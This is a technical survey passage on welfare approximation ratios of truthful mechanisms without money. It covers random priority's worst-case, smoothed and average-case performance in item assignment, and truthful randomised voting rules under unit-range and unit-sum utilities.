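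Choosing the best equilibrium instead of the worst does not help most mechanisms either. In many of them, including random priority and probabilistic serial, each agent has a report that guarantees an outcome at least as good as a uniform lottery, whatever the others do. Suppose ten agents each value a different one of ten items at 1, and ninety others value each of those items at 0.1. Each of the ninety can guarantee an expected value of 0.01, which requires a one-in-ten chance of a popular item. Together they take nine of the ten items on average, so welfare is at most 1.9 out of 10, even in the best equilibrium.

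Mechanisms without such a safe report can exceed the limit. One of them picks an agent at random, gives that agent its favourite item and assigns the rest using only that agent's report. The agent does not care how the rest are assigned, so in the best equilibrium its report suits the others and the ratio is a constant. In the worst equilibrium the ratio is at most of order 1/n.

Under unit-sum, giving up truthfulness gains at most a constant factor in the worst equilibrium, while under unit-range a larger gain remains possible. Random priority's guarantee requires only that agents see that honesty cannot hurt them, whereas probabilistic serial's requires them to reach an equilibrium, which depends on what everybody else reports. *Social Welfare in Algorithmic Mechanism Design Without Money* (Filos-Ratsikas, 2015) concludes that both are "excellent choices" when there are many items and welfare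 is the goal. That is fair as a comparison with other mechanisms, but random priority's approximation ratio with 10,000 agents is still no more than 0.015.

The equilibrium guarantee weakens when agents want several items each. In that setting, according to *The Price of Anarchy of the Asymmetric One-Sided Allocation Problem* (2023), the ratio of probabilistic serial with n agents and m items is at least of order 1/(√n · log m). Some dependence on m is unavoidable for this mechanism, so its guarantee gets worse as items are added, even with n fixed.

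## Random priority on average and near the worst case

With 10,000 agents, random priority's worst-case ratio is at most 0.015, but the profile that gives this bound is very unusual. All agents rank the items identically, and nearly every value is close to 0 or 1. A university room lottery may never involve such a profile. In *Smoothed and Average-case Approximation Ratios of Mechanisms*, Deng, Gao and Zhang therefore replaced the worst case with two milder measures.

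Both measures use unit-range values and divide the optimum by the achieved welfare, so they are at least 1 and lower is better. For the average-case ratio, Deng, Gao and Zhang draw the profile at random and take the expected value of the fraction:

$$r_{\text{average}}(J) = \mathbb E_{\mathbf u}\left[\frac{\mathrm{OPT}(\mathbf u)}{W_J(\mathbf u)}\right],$$

where OPT is the optimal welfare and $W_J$ is the expected welfare of mechanism J. Each agent has one value fixed at 0 and one at 1, and the rest are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

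The smoothed ratio still looks for the worst profile, but it adds random noise to each profile before measuring. Spielman and Teng invented this kind of analysis to explain why the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear optimisation, usually runs fast although a few inputs make it very slow. For mechanisms, the definition is

$$r_{\text{smoothed}}(J) = \max_{\mathbf u}\; \mathbb E_{G}\left[\frac{\mathrm{OPT}(\mathbf u + \sigma\lVert \mathbf u\rVert G)}{W_J(\mathbf u + \sigma\lVert \mathbf u\rVert G)}\right].$$

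G is a table of independent standard normal numbers, σ sets the size of the noise, and ‖**u**‖ measures the size of the whole table of values. Each agent's values of 0 and 1 stay fixed under the noise, and all other values stay between 0 and 1.

Deng, Gao and Zhang prove that random priority's average-case ratio is at most 1 + e, or about 3.72, and that its smoothed ratio is at most about 9/σ when the number of agents, n, is large. They call the smoothed ratio constant because it depends on σ but not on n. They left the unit-sum case open.

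The average of a fraction is at least the reciprocal of the average of its inverse, so these results give lower bounds on ratios between 0 and 1. Random priority achieves on average at least 1/3.72, or 27 per cent, of the optimum, and at least about σ/9 with noise. For σ = 0.1 that is 0.011, which exceeds the worst-case guarantee of 0.61/√n only when there are more than about 3,000 agents.

### Why noise breaks up the bad profiles

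Random priority does badly on the profile of a hundred identical rankings because, once item 1 is gone, the ninety agents who want only that item take the items that the ten agents with graded values want.

Suppose we add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. All agents still want item 1 most, because its value is fixed at 1, but they now rank the other items differently. The ninety spread their choices over nearly a hundred items, so items 2 to 10 are often still available when a graded agent picks.

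The noise also raises the low values, because a value near 0 can only move up. With this much noise, such a value averages about 0.08. Each of the ninety agents picks the best item left, which is worth about 0.2 to it on average, so together they get around 20. The optimum also rises, but to no more than about 35, so the ratio increases from 0.145 to more than 0.5.

The profile with the specialists and the crowd is just as fragile, because noise of 0.1 is much larger than the crowd's values for the specialists' items.

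The amount of noise depends on how the size of the table, ‖**u**‖, is measured. If ‖**u**‖ is the largest entry, it equals 1, and the noise has standard deviation σ, as in the example. If ‖**u**‖ is the Euclidean norm (the square root of the sum of all the squared values), it is at least √n, because each of the n agents has a value of 1. With 10,000 agents and σ = 0.01, the noise has a standard deviation of at least 1, which is as wide as the whole scale and leaves little of the original profile. The proof covers both norms, but the perturbation is small only under the first.

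### The average of a ratio and the ratio of averages

Bayesian mechanism design, which also assumes a known distribution of preferences, normally divides expected welfare by the expected optimum. Ezra, Leonardi and colleagues (2022), in *Prophet Inequalities via the Expected Competitive Ratio*, call this the ratio of expectations, and call the average of welfare divided by the optimum the expected ratio. The two can differ a lot. Suppose a hundred agents are equally likely to have the profile with identical rankings or one in which everybody wants a different item.

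| Profile | Optimum | Random priority | Achieved ÷ optimum | Optimum ÷ achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical rankings | 10 | 1.45 | 0.145 | 6.9 |
| Everyone wants a different item | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Average of the two | 55 | 50.7 | 0.57 | 3.9 |

The expected ratio is 0.57. The ratio of expectations is higher, at 50.7/55 or 0.92, because it gives more weight to profiles with a large optimum. Deng, Gao and Zhang's measure is 3.9, and its reciprocal is only 0.25, because dividing by the achieved welfare gives the most weight to the bad profile.

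Ezra and colleagues study a decision-maker who sees options one at a time and must accept or reject each on the spot. They compare the result with the best choice in hindsight. In one of their examples, the first box is always worth 1, and the second is worth 10,000 with probability 1 per cent and almost nothing otherwise. Always taking the first box has an expected ratio above 0.99 but a ratio of expectations below 0.01. In another example, a standard rule has a ratio of expectations of about a half but an expected ratio near 0.

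Deng, Gao and Zhang argue that the right measure depends on how often the mechanism runs. They prefer the expected ratio for New York City's school assignment, which uses random priority occasionally, in a supplementary round. For online advertising auctions, which run every day, they prefer the ratio of expectations because good days make up for bad ones. Ezra and colleagues disagree, arguing that even if a platform allocates something every day, the customers on a given day may want a fair chance that day, and the expected ratio protects them better. That seems right where different people take part each time, since someone who loses today doesn't benefit from good results on other days.

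### What ignoring the reports achieves

Even a mechanism that ignores all reports achieves a constant ratio on average, so a constant ratio is less of an improvement on 1/√n than it sounds. Under the uniform distribution, each agent expects 1/2 from a randomly assigned item, so this mechanism's average welfare is n/2, while the optimum is below n. Deng, Gao and Zhang make this calculation to show that the ratio of expectations is easy to bound. That ratio is above 0.5 for the mechanism that ignores reports, whereas their guarantee for random priority is 0.27.

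The proof starts from the fact that random priority gives each agent at least as much as a uniform lottery over the items, which ignores agents' preferences. It uses this lower bound to show that low welfare is very unlikely. The guarantee is so low because the proof uses almost nothing that distinguishes random priority from the lottery.

The smoothed result has the same weakness. With noise of size σ, every value that is not fixed averages at least about 0.8σ when σ is small. The uninformed mechanism therefore gets about 0.8σn, and since the optimum is at most n, its ratio is at least about 0.8σ, which exceeds the proven σ/9. The smoothed guarantee therefore does not distinguish it from random priority, even though its worst-case ratio of 1/n is far lower.

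*Average-case Analysis of the Assignment Problem with Independent Preferences* (Gao and Zhang, 2019) extends the average-case result to values drawn independently from any common distribution. If the mean value is μ, the average ratio of optimal welfare to random priority's welfare is at most about 1/μ for large n. For uniform values, this lowers the bound from 3.72 to 2, which is again the ratio the uninformed mechanism achieves.

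Gao and Zhang also allow a different distribution for each agent and item, provided that the means sum to order n² and the variances to something that grows faster than n. They call these conditions mild, but the first excludes the kind of profile on which random priority does badly. In the profile of a hundred identical rankings, the values sum to only 145 out of a possible 10,000, and with n agents the sum is about 1.5n. When the values are high enough for the optimum to be close to n, the bound of Adamczyk and colleagues already guarantees 37 per cent of the optimum on every such profile, without any probabilistic assumption.

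For uniform values, it is possible to calculate how well random priority really does. (It is simpler here to drop the fixed 0 and 1.) An agent who chooses among m remaining items expects m/(m + 1) from the best of them. Adding this up over all turns gives

$$\sum_{m=1}^{n}\frac{m}{m+1} \;=\; n + 1 - \left(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n+1}\right).$$

A theorem on random tables, which Nikzad (2022) recounts in *Rank-optimal assignments in uniform markets*, gives an estimate of the optimum. If the entries of a large square table are independent and exponentially distributed with mean 1, the smallest sum obtainable by picking one entry from each row and column is about π²/6, or 1.64. The amounts by which uniform values fall short of 1 behave the same way, since only the smallest ones matter.

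| Agents | Ignoring the reports | Random priority | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 95.8 | about 98.4 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 9,991.2 | about 9,998.4 |

Random priority thus achieves 97 per cent of the optimum with 100 agents and more than 99.9 per cent with 10,000. The journal version of the original paper, Deng, Gao and Zhang's *Beyond the worst-case analysis of random priority* (2022), calls the mechanism "nearly optimal" on average for independent values.

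Random priority has a higher exact average welfare than the uninformed mechanism. Its average is the same as that of a fixed queue, in which the same people always choose first, because the distribution of profiles treats all agents alike.

The same thing happens in scheduling without payments, where Koutsoupias gave two truthful mechanisms for n machines. Their worst-case approximation ratios are (n + 1)/2, which is the best possible, and n. Zhang (2017), in *Average-case Approximation Ratio of Scheduling without Payments*, proved that the better mechanism's ratio is constant on average when the machines' costs are independent and identically distributed. Gao and Zhang (2022), in *On Scheduling Mechanisms Beyond the Worst Case*, found that the average ratios of both mechanisms converge to the same constant.

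### When people want the same things

Independent values describe most real preferences poorly, because students tend to agree about which rooms are good, and parents about which schools are good. Gao and Zhang leave the average-case ratio under correlated preferences as an open problem, but economists had already studied one important kind of correlation.

Che and Tercieux (2018), in *Payoff equivalence of efficient mechanisms in large matching markets*, let an agent's utility depend on a common value, which is the same for everyone, and a personal component, which is independent across agents and items. They prove that as the market grows, every Pareto-efficient mechanism comes arbitrarily close to the highest conceivable welfare. An assignment is Pareto-efficient if no other assignment would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Random priority and a fixed queue always produce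 such assignments.

Suppose all items have the same common value and 500 of 10,000 are left when an agent's turn comes. The chance that none of them is in the top 5 per cent of the agent's personal scale is 0.95 to the power of 500, which is less than one in a hundred billion. Nearly everyone therefore gets an item they like almost as much as possible. If everyone considers some items better, the order of choosing determines who gets those items but hardly affects total welfare.

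Che and Tercieux compared efficient mechanisms in simulations with 1,000 agents and found that their welfare was within 1 per cent of each other. They also compared such mechanisms on data from New York City's school choice programme, and report that the results support their theorem.

Agreement about which items are best is therefore not enough to make random priority perform badly. Agents must also differ in how much they care about getting those items, which Che and Tercieux's model rules out by giving everyone the same utility function. They show what happens without that assumption. Suppose half the items are better and everyone takes a better item while one is left. Half the agents gain an extra 1 from a better item, and the other half gain little. The personal component is worth up to 1 to everybody. In a large market, welfare per agent is close to 1.5 if the agents who care choose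 first and close to 1 if they choose last. A random order gives 1.25, which is 83 per cent of the optimum.

Making the agents who care rarer and the personal component smaller brings back the bad profile. Let a tenth of the items be better and let a tenth of the agents value these at 1. Everything else is worth at most s to anyone, apart from one item that all agents value at 1, which keeps the profile on the unit-range scale. The better items go to the first tenth of the queue, and only a tenth of those agents care about them, so the ratio in a large market is

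$$\frac{0.01 + 0.99\,s}{0.1 + 0.9\,s}.$$

This is 0.92 for s = 0.5, 0.57 for s = 0.1 and 0.18 for s = 0.01. How well random priority does therefore depends on how much people who miss out on the popular items like what they get instead. In a room lottery, it would matter whether students who miss out on the popular rooms each consider some other room nearly as good or consider all the other rooms equally dismal.

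### Approvals, ranks and data

The average is informative for some distributions. *Asymptotic welfare performance of Boston assignment algorithms* (2022) studies independent, uniformly random rankings in which each agent values its top k items at 1 and the rest at 0. In the limit, the average welfare per agent under a serial dictatorship is k/(k + 1), which is 0.5 for k = 1 and 0.75 for k = 3.

For k = 1, an agent halfway through the queue has an even chance of finding its favourite item still available, and random priority satisfies about half of all agents. The optimum satisfies one agent for every item that is somebody's favourite, which is a fraction 1 − 1/e, or 0.63, of all agents. Random priority therefore achieves about 79 per cent of the optimum. The uninformed mechanism satisfies about one agent, however many there are, so it does far worse than random priority on this distribution.

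The paper also shows that the naive Boston algorithm beats serial dictatorship for every k. That algorithm gives each item to one of the agents who rank it first, then lets the losers apply for their second choices, and so on. It is not truthful, because an agent can do better by not applying first for an item that many others want.

The differences between the mechanisms are clearer in ranks than under uniform values. Nikzad measures the average position of agents' assigned items on their own lists when rankings are independent and uniformly random. He proves that under the best assignment this average stays below a constant, however large the market, and in his simulations it is about 1.83. Under random priority it grows with the logarithm of n, to about 4.2 for 100 agents and 8.8 for 10,000. Under the uninformed mechanism it is about 50 and 5,000 for the same market sizes.

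This is compatible with the near-perfect welfare ratios, because if values are uniform, the ninth-best of 10,000 items is worth about 0.999, and getting a ninth choice instead of a second barely changes a sum of values. Nikzad also shows that no truthful mechanism can always achieve the best average rank. A mechanism can achieve it if honesty only has to be the best strategy on average, for agents who expect the others to be honest.

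Nikzad reports a field comparison by Budish and Cantillon (2012), who used data from Harvard Business School, where each student takes ten courses. The school allocates courses by a draft, which is not truthful. Based on students' true preferences from a survey, the average rank of a student's courses was 7.99 under the draft and would have been 8.74 under random priority. A student who got all ten favourites would average 5.5.

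Studies that estimate random priority's expected welfare from such data can simulate the queue many times. Caragiannis and Homrighausen (2024), in *Estimating the Expected Social Welfare and Cost of Random Serial Dictatorship*, prove that calculating it exactly is #P-hard, so no efficient exact method is likely to exist. To come within a fraction ε of the true value on every profile, the number of simulated queues must be proportional to n/ε², where n is the number of agents. For 1,000 agents and an error of 5 per cent, that is of the order of 400,000 simulations, and more if the result must be very reliable.

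Rankings alone do not determine a welfare ratio, so a researcher has to assign values to ranks. One common choice is to have values fall in equal steps, from 1 for the first choice to 1/n for the last. On this scale, any serial dictatorship achieves at least half the optimum (*Social Welfare in One-sided Matching Markets without Money*, 2011). The agent in position t gets its t-th choice or better, so total welfare is at least (n + 1)/2, while the optimum is at most n. A uniformly random assignment that ignores the rankings also gets exactly (n + 1)/2 on average.

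## Electing one candidate when every voter's scores run from 0 to 1

An election gives every voter the same outcome, unlike random priority, which can give each person a different room. Suppose n voters with unit-range values choose one of m candidates, which could also be policies or meeting dates. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen compare every mechanism with range voting, which elects the candidate with the highest total score. If all voters score honestly, range voting maximises social welfare, so its ratio is 1.

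With two candidates, each voter gives one of them 1 and the other 0. Range voting is then the same as a majority vote, so nobody can gain by lying. With three candidates, voters can gain by exaggerating.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 2.3 | 2 | 1 |

Candidate A wins if everyone is honest. Voter 1 prefers B and can make B win by scoring A at 0, which lowers A's total to 1.6.

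In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if at least three candidates can win, a deterministic truthful mechanism must be a dictatorship, which always elects the favourite of one fixed voter. Suppose the dictator gives X a score of 1 and Y slightly less, while the other n − 1 voters give Y a score of 1 and every other candidate 0. Electing X gives a welfare of 1 and electing Y would give almost n, so the ratio is about 1/n, and a truthful mechanism can do better only by using a lottery.

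### Gibbard's theorem on lotteries

In 1977 Gibbard described all the truthful randomised mechanisms that use only the voters' rankings. Each is a mixture of truthful unilateral rules and truthful duple rules. A unilateral rule depends only on the ballot of one fixed voter. A duple rule fixes two candidates in advance, and nobody else can win. The theorem assumes that voters are never indifferent between two candidates.

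If a mechanism also treats all voters alike and all candidates alike, it must be a random mixture of top-q rules and votes between two random candidates. A top-q rule draws a random voter and elects a random one of that voter's q favourites. Mixtures of top-q rules can give the places on the drawn ballot any probabilities that don't increase down the ballot, so voters who rank honestly give the largest probabilities to the candidates they like most. For three candidates, using the top-1 rule 20 per cent of the time, the top-2 rule 20 per cent and the top-3 rule 60 per cent gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

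The top-1 rule, called random favourite here, is known in many papers as the uniform random dictatorship. Lederer (2025) explains in *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* that it is the only truthful ordinal mechanism that treats voters equally and always elects a candidate whom everybody ranks first. But it leaves the result to chance as soon as two voters have different favourites. To reduce this randomness, Lederer requires truthfulness only for voters who care mainly about their favourite. One resulting rule elects a candidate for certain if all but k voters rank that candidate first, and otherwise uses random favourite. On the 0-to-1 scale, voters have no reason to misreport under this rule if their second choice is worth at most 1/(k + 1) to them.

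A mechanism is mixed-unilateral if it is a lottery over truthful unilateral rules, so that one randomly drawn ballot determines the winner's chances. It may use the numbers on that ballot, as the quadratic lottery does, in which case Gibbard's theorem does not cover it. A vote between two random candidates is ordinal but not mixed-unilateral, because it needs everyone's ballot.

### Three simple mechanisms

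The easiest mechanism to beat should be one that ignores the ballots and elects a candidate uniformly at random. With n voters and m candidates, each voter gives some candidate a score of 1, so all the scores add up to at least n and a random candidate's expected total is at least n/m. The optimum is at most n, so the ratio is at least 1/m. It equals 1/m when every voter gives the same candidate 1 and all the others 0.

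Random favourite does little better in the worst case. Suppose every voter scores X just below 1, one other candidate at 1 and the rest near 0, with the voters' favourites divided evenly among the other m − 1 candidates. X's total is almost n, but X never wins. The winner's total is only about n/(m − 1), so the ratio is again of order 1/m.

Random majority draws two candidates at random and elects the winner of a majority vote. Although a majority vote is optimal when there are only two candidates, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen put the ratio of random majority at order 1/m² for m candidates, which is lower than the ratio of electing a random candidate. Suppose just under half of the voters want only F and rank G last, and just under half want only G and rank F last. The few remaining voters prefer every other candidate to both. Each of the other candidates then narrowly beats both F and G,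 even though hardly any voter values them. F or G can win only if the draw pairs them, which happens about once in 5,000 elections with 100 candidates.

### Beating the random candidate

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen improve on the ratio 1/m by mixing two rules. With probability 3/4, their mechanism elects a random candidate. Otherwise it uses the top-q rule with q = ⌊√m⌋. They prove that its ratio is at least 0.37/m^(3/4).

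Because the mechanism is ordinal, it is again enough to check profiles in which every value is close to 0 or 1. A voter likes a candidate if the voter's value for that candidate is close to 1, and X is the candidate with the highest total value. With 10,000 candidates, q is 100, and there are three cases.

1. At most 20 per cent of voters like X, so the optimum is at most 0.2n. A random candidate has an average total of at least n/10,000, and the mechanism elects a random candidate three times out of four. The ratio is at least 0.000375.
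2. Voters like five or more candidates each on average. A random candidate then averages at least 5n/10,000. The optimum is at most n, so the ratio is again at least 0.000375.
3. More than 20 per cent of voters like X, and voters like fewer than five candidates each on average. A voter who likes X but ranks X below 100th place must like more than 100 candidates, and at most 5 per cent of voters can do so without pushing the average above five. At least 15 per cent therefore have X in their top 100. The top-100 rule elects X with probability at least 0.15/100, and the mechanism uses this rule a quarter of the time, which gives 0.000375 once more.

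This guarantee is nearly four times that of a random candidate. But if every voter scores X at 1 and all other candidates at 0, the mechanism elects X only about once in 390 elections, whereas random favourite always elects X. Doing better on this easy profile would not raise the worst-case ratio, because harder profiles determine the minimum.

### Lee's mechanism and a correction

Lee (2013), in *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes*, proposed a mechanism that uses random favourite with probability 1/2 and otherwise uses a top-q rule with a shorter list, q = m^(1/3). Lee states that its ratio is of order m^(−2/3).

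The proof changes each voter's values, without changing the voter's effect on the lottery or raising the ratio, until every voter belongs to one of three groups:

- a share a of the voters like X and have X among their top q;
- a share b like only their favourite, who is not X;
- a share c like exactly q + 1 candidates, with X in the last place among them.

The optimum is then (a + c)n, and adding up the welfare that comes from each group gives

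$$\text{ratio} \;\ge\; \frac{a}{2q} + \frac{b^2 + q\,c^2}{2m(a+c)}.$$

The first term is the probability that the top-q rule elects X. The b² term comes from voters who like only their favourite. These bn voters have fewer than m candidates to like, so the favourite of a randomly chosen one has on average at least bn/m supporters. The c² term comes from the same argument applied to voters who each like q candidates.

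The last step of Lee's proof relies on an algebra mistake when a is small, giving the c² term too high a power of m. With a = 0 and c = 1/√q, the formula gives only about √q/m, which is of order m^(−5/6), lower than m^(−2/3).

The mechanism does perform this badly on some profiles. Suppose there are a million candidates besides X, so that q is 100. (Twenty yes-or-no questions have about a million possible combinations of answers.) Split these candidates into two halves. A tenth of the voters each give scores of nearly 1 to 100 candidates from one half and to X, whom they rank 101st. The other nine tenths each like only one candidate, from the other half, and fill the rest of their top 100 from that half too. Support is spread evenly among the candidates in each half.

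X never wins, although n/10 voters like X. With probability 0.9, the mechanism draws a voter from the larger group and elects a candidate with 0.9n/500,000 supporters. With probability 0.1, it draws from the smaller group and elects a candidate with 0.1n × 100/500,000 supporters. On average the winner has 3.6 supporters per million voters, so the ratio is 0.000036. On larger profiles built in the same way, the ratio falls like 4/m^(5/6).

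On this profile, a random candidate does about three times better than a random voter's favourite, because the random candidate is in the better-supported half of the field half the time and the favourite is there only one time in ten. Replacing random favourite with a random candidate in Lee's mixture is enough to achieve the order m^(−2/3). The resulting mechanism is Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen's with a shorter list and different weights, and the proof of its guarantee is short. Let a be the share of voters who like X and have X among their top q, as before, and let c now be the share who like X but rank X lower, and who must therefore like more than q candidates.

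- If c is at least as large as a, the optimum is at most 2cn. The scores in the profile add up to at least cqn, so a random candidate averages cqn/m. That is a share q/(2m) of the optimum, or half of m^(−2/3).
- If a is larger than c, the optimum is at most 2an. A random candidate averages at least n/m, a share 1/(2am) of the optimum, and the top-q rule elects X with probability at least a/q. The product of these two numbers is 1/(2qm), so the larger one is at least 0.7m^(−2/3).

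The mechanism uses each rule half the time, so its ratio is at least a quarter of m^(−2/3). A mechanism that uses random favourite, a random candidate and the top-q rule a third of the time each has a ratio of the same order. If every voter ranks the same candidate first, this second mechanism elects that candidate at least a third of the time.

### A profile with 1,001 candidates

No truthful ordinal mechanism and no mixed-unilateral mechanism has a ratio of higher order than m^(−2/3). Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove this with a single profile, which has 1,100 voters when there are 1,001 candidates (X and 1,000 others).

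- One hundred supporters of X each value ten other candidates at nearly 1 and X only a tiny bit less, so X is 11th on their ballots. They value everyone else at nearly 0. No two supporters have any of their ten favourites in common.
- One thousand other voters each want a different one of the 1,000 candidates besides X. They value X at 0 and everyone else at nearly 0.

X's total is almost 100. Each of the other candidates has a total of about 2, with about 1 from a supporter of X and 1 from one of the thousand. A mechanism can therefore achieve much more than 2 per cent of the optimum only if it elects X often.

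The top-10 rule never elects X. The top-11 rule elects X if it draws a supporter's ballot, with probability 1/11, and then picks the last of the eleven names, also with probability 1/11, so X wins with probability 1/121. X contributes about 0.8 to expected welfare and the other candidates about 2, for a total of 2.8 per cent of the optimum. A longer list makes the rule even less likely to elect X from a supporter's ballot. A vote between two random candidates includes X with probability only 2/1,001.

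A mixed-unilateral mechanism that uses the scores cannot do much better. By the symmetrisation lemma, we can assume that it treats all candidates alike. If X had a higher chance of winning on a supporter's ballot than one of the ten candidates above X, the supporter could swap the two scores and give the higher chance to the candidate they prefer. Truthfulness rules this out, so X's chance is at most 1/11 when a supporter's ballot is drawn. On the thousand ballots with X in last place, it is at most 1/1,001. X therefore wins less than 1 per cent of the time, and welfare is at most 2.9 per cent of the optimum. For all m ≥ 20, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen state a limit of 5/m^(2/3) on profiles of this kind. Copying every voter the same number of times extends the argument to larger electorates.

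The ten near-equals ahead of X make the profile hard for every rule. If supporters put only two candidates ahead of X, the top-3 rule would elect X about 3 per cent of the time and achieve 4.2 per cent of the optimum. If they put fifty ahead of X, the average rival would have a total of 6, and even electing a candidate at random would achieve about 6 per cent.

### Three candidates

With few candidates, constant factors matter more than orders of magnitude. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen bounded the best ratios for three candidates to within a few hundredths for some classes of mechanisms. Suppose some voters rank the candidates A, B, C and the others rank them C, B, A. These rankings do not show whether B is a good compromise or whether nobody wants B. In one such profile, 70 per cent of voters prefer A, 30 per cent prefer C, and everyone values B at nearly 0. In another, the voters divide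 equally between A and C, and everyone values B at nearly 1.

| Mechanism | Ratio if B is worth almost nothing | Ratio if B is worth nearly 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random favourite | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Top-2 rule | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| 49% random favourite, 51% top-2 rule | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Quadratic lottery | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 29% random favourite, 71% quadratic lottery | 0.70 | 0.68 |

Random favourite never elects B, and the top-2 rule elects B half the time on both profiles. The quadratic lottery elects B one time in six when B is worthless and half the time when B is nearly as good as the favourite. Its worst-case ratio is exactly (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Mixing it with random favourite raises the ratio to more than 0.660.

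To find the best ordinal mechanism, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen treat the problem as a game between a designer, who chooses a mixture of the rules that Gibbard's theorem allows, and an opponent, who chooses the profile. With three candidates and values near 0 or 1, there are only twelve types of ballot, so a profile can be described by the share of voters casting each type. Finding the worst shares for a given mixture is a quadratic optimisation problem that software can solve exactly. Five profiles with 23,000 voters each are enough to prove the upper bounds on the ratio, because no mixture does well on all of them.

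| Truthful mechanisms for three candidates | Best ratio at least | Best ratio at most |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal and mixed-unilateral | 0.610 | 0.611 |
| Ordinal | 0.616 | 0.641 |
| Mixed-unilateral | 0.660 | 0.750 |
| All | 0.660 | 0.94 |

Using random favourite 49 per cent of the time and the top-2 rule 51 per cent of the time gives the ratio of 0.610. Using random majority about 6 per cent of the time, and the other two rules correspondingly less, raises the ratio to 0.616. This exceeds the limit of 0.611 for ordinal mechanisms that use one voter's ballot, so ordinal mechanisms provably do better with more than one ballot, though the gain may be less than 0.01. A mechanism that uses the scores on a single ballot can achieve at least 0.660, while no mechanism that uses only rankings can exceed 0.641.

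The table does not show whether any truthful mechanism has a higher ratio than the best mixed-unilateral one. The mixed-unilateral limit of 0.750 comes from the profile on which everyone values B at nearly 1. If the winner depends on one ballot, a truthful mechanism cannot elect that voter's second choice more than half the time, by the same swapping argument as before. A mechanism that combines several voters' scores might elect B more often, but nobody has found a truthful one with a higher ratio.

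For very small electorates, the best ordinal ratio can be found exactly, and with three voters it is 2/3. To see why it cannot be higher, suppose the voters rank the candidates A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Each candidate is first once, second once and third once, so a symmetric ordinal mechanism must elect each with probability 1/3. If the voter who ranks A second values A at nearly 1, and the other two value their second choices at nearly 0, A's total is close to 2 and the other totals are close to 1. Expected welfare is then about 4/3, two thirds of the optimum. Random majority achieves at least this ratio on every profile with three voters and three candidates.

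### A limit for every truthful mechanism

The last row of the table must cover mechanisms that use every score on every ballot. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen prove the limit of 0.94 with the three voters from the range-voting example, whose scores total 2.3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. The proof assumes, for contradiction, that a truthful mechanism has a ratio of at least 0.94.

1. On the honest profile its welfare must be at least 0.94 × 2.3 = 2.162. B, the next best candidate, is worth only 2, so A must win with probability at least 0.54.
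2. Voter 1 values B at 1 and A at 0.7. The expected utility of voter 1 is therefore at most 0.54 × 0.7 + 0.46 × 1 = 0.838.
3. If voter 1 reports a value of almost 0 for A, the reported totals become 1.6 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. The mechanism must now reach a welfare of 0.94 × 2 = 1.88 on the reported values.
4. Among all the lotteries that reach 1.88, the worst for voter 1 elects B with probability 0.88 and C otherwise. It gives voter 1 a true expected utility of 0.88, which is more than 0.838, so the lie pays.

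Adding candidates whom nobody values and copying the voters extends the upper bound to larger elections. The bound of 0.94 is slightly loose, because the same two profiles rule out any ratio above 40/43, or about 0.930.

For large m, a constant upper bound such as 0.94 is far above a guarantee of order m^(−2/3). The upper bound of order m^(−2/3) applies only to ordinal and mixed-unilateral mechanisms, so it does not establish Lee's conclusion that no truthful mechanism can do better. One of Lee's arguments also assumes that every truthful mechanism is ordinal, but the quadratic lottery is truthful and not ordinal. A truthful mechanism that combines the scores on several ballots could still have a ratio of a higher order.

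Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen have a limit that covers every truthful voting mechanism if voters may be indifferent between candidates. They treat each possible assignment of items to agents as a candidate, which each agent values according to the item it would receive. Any truthful voting mechanism then becomes a truthful mechanism for assigning items, so the limit of order 1/√n for n agents applies. But there are so many possible assignments that the limit is only of order log log m/log m in terms of the number of candidates m. For the profile of 10,000 agents with specialists and a crowd, a limit of about 0.04 needs about 10^408 candidates, whereas m^(−2/3) would be 10^(−272). The proof also uses ties, because an agent is indifferent between all assignments that give it the same item. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen left open whether it works without them.

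No one has yet described all truthful mechanisms that use scores, as Gibbard did for those that use rankings. His related 1978 theorem covers only ballots with a finite number of possible answers, not scores that can take any value between 0 and 1. The survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) cites no stronger limit for the unit-range scale, and no later result appears to have settled the question. For scores that add up to 1, *On the Welfare of Cardinal Voting Mechanisms* (Bhaskar and Ghosh, 2018) proves that no truthful mechanism of any kind has a ratio of a higher order than 1/√m. That bound does not carry over to the unit-range scale, because rescaling each voter's scores to run from 0 to 1 changes the candidates' totals and can change which candidate is best.

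## The same election when every voter's scores add up to 1

Rescaling the scores also changes how fast the best ratio falls as the number of candidates m grows. For truthful mechanisms that use only rankings, it falls like m^(−2/3) when every voter's scores run from 0 to 1, and more slowly, like 1/√(m log m), when every voter's scores add up to 1. With only two or three candidates, however, the unit-sum ratio is lower.

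Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal social choice functions*, adopt the unit-sum scale so that every voter has an equal pool of "utility points" to divide among the candidates. Most work on this scale reports distortion instead of the approximation ratio. Procaccia and Rosenschein coined the term in 2006 for the welfare lost when a rule is given the voters' rankings but not the numbers behind them, as Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2020) recount in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*. Distortion is calculated on the assumption that the rankings are honest. For an ordinal mechanism that is also truthful, it is the inverse of the approximation ratio.

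### Two candidates

A majority vote between two candidates is optimal under unit-range, but its ratio under unit-sum is only 1/3. Suppose just over half of 100 voters slightly prefer A and value both candidates at about 0.5, while the rest value B at 1 and A at 0. A wins with a total of about 25, although B's total is about 75.

Bhaskar, Dani and Ghosh (2018) prove in *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization in Multi-Winner Elections* that every truthful mechanism for two candidates is ordinal, so it cannot use the sizes of the voters' scores. A voter who prefers A, however strongly, will send whichever report gives A the highest chance of winning.

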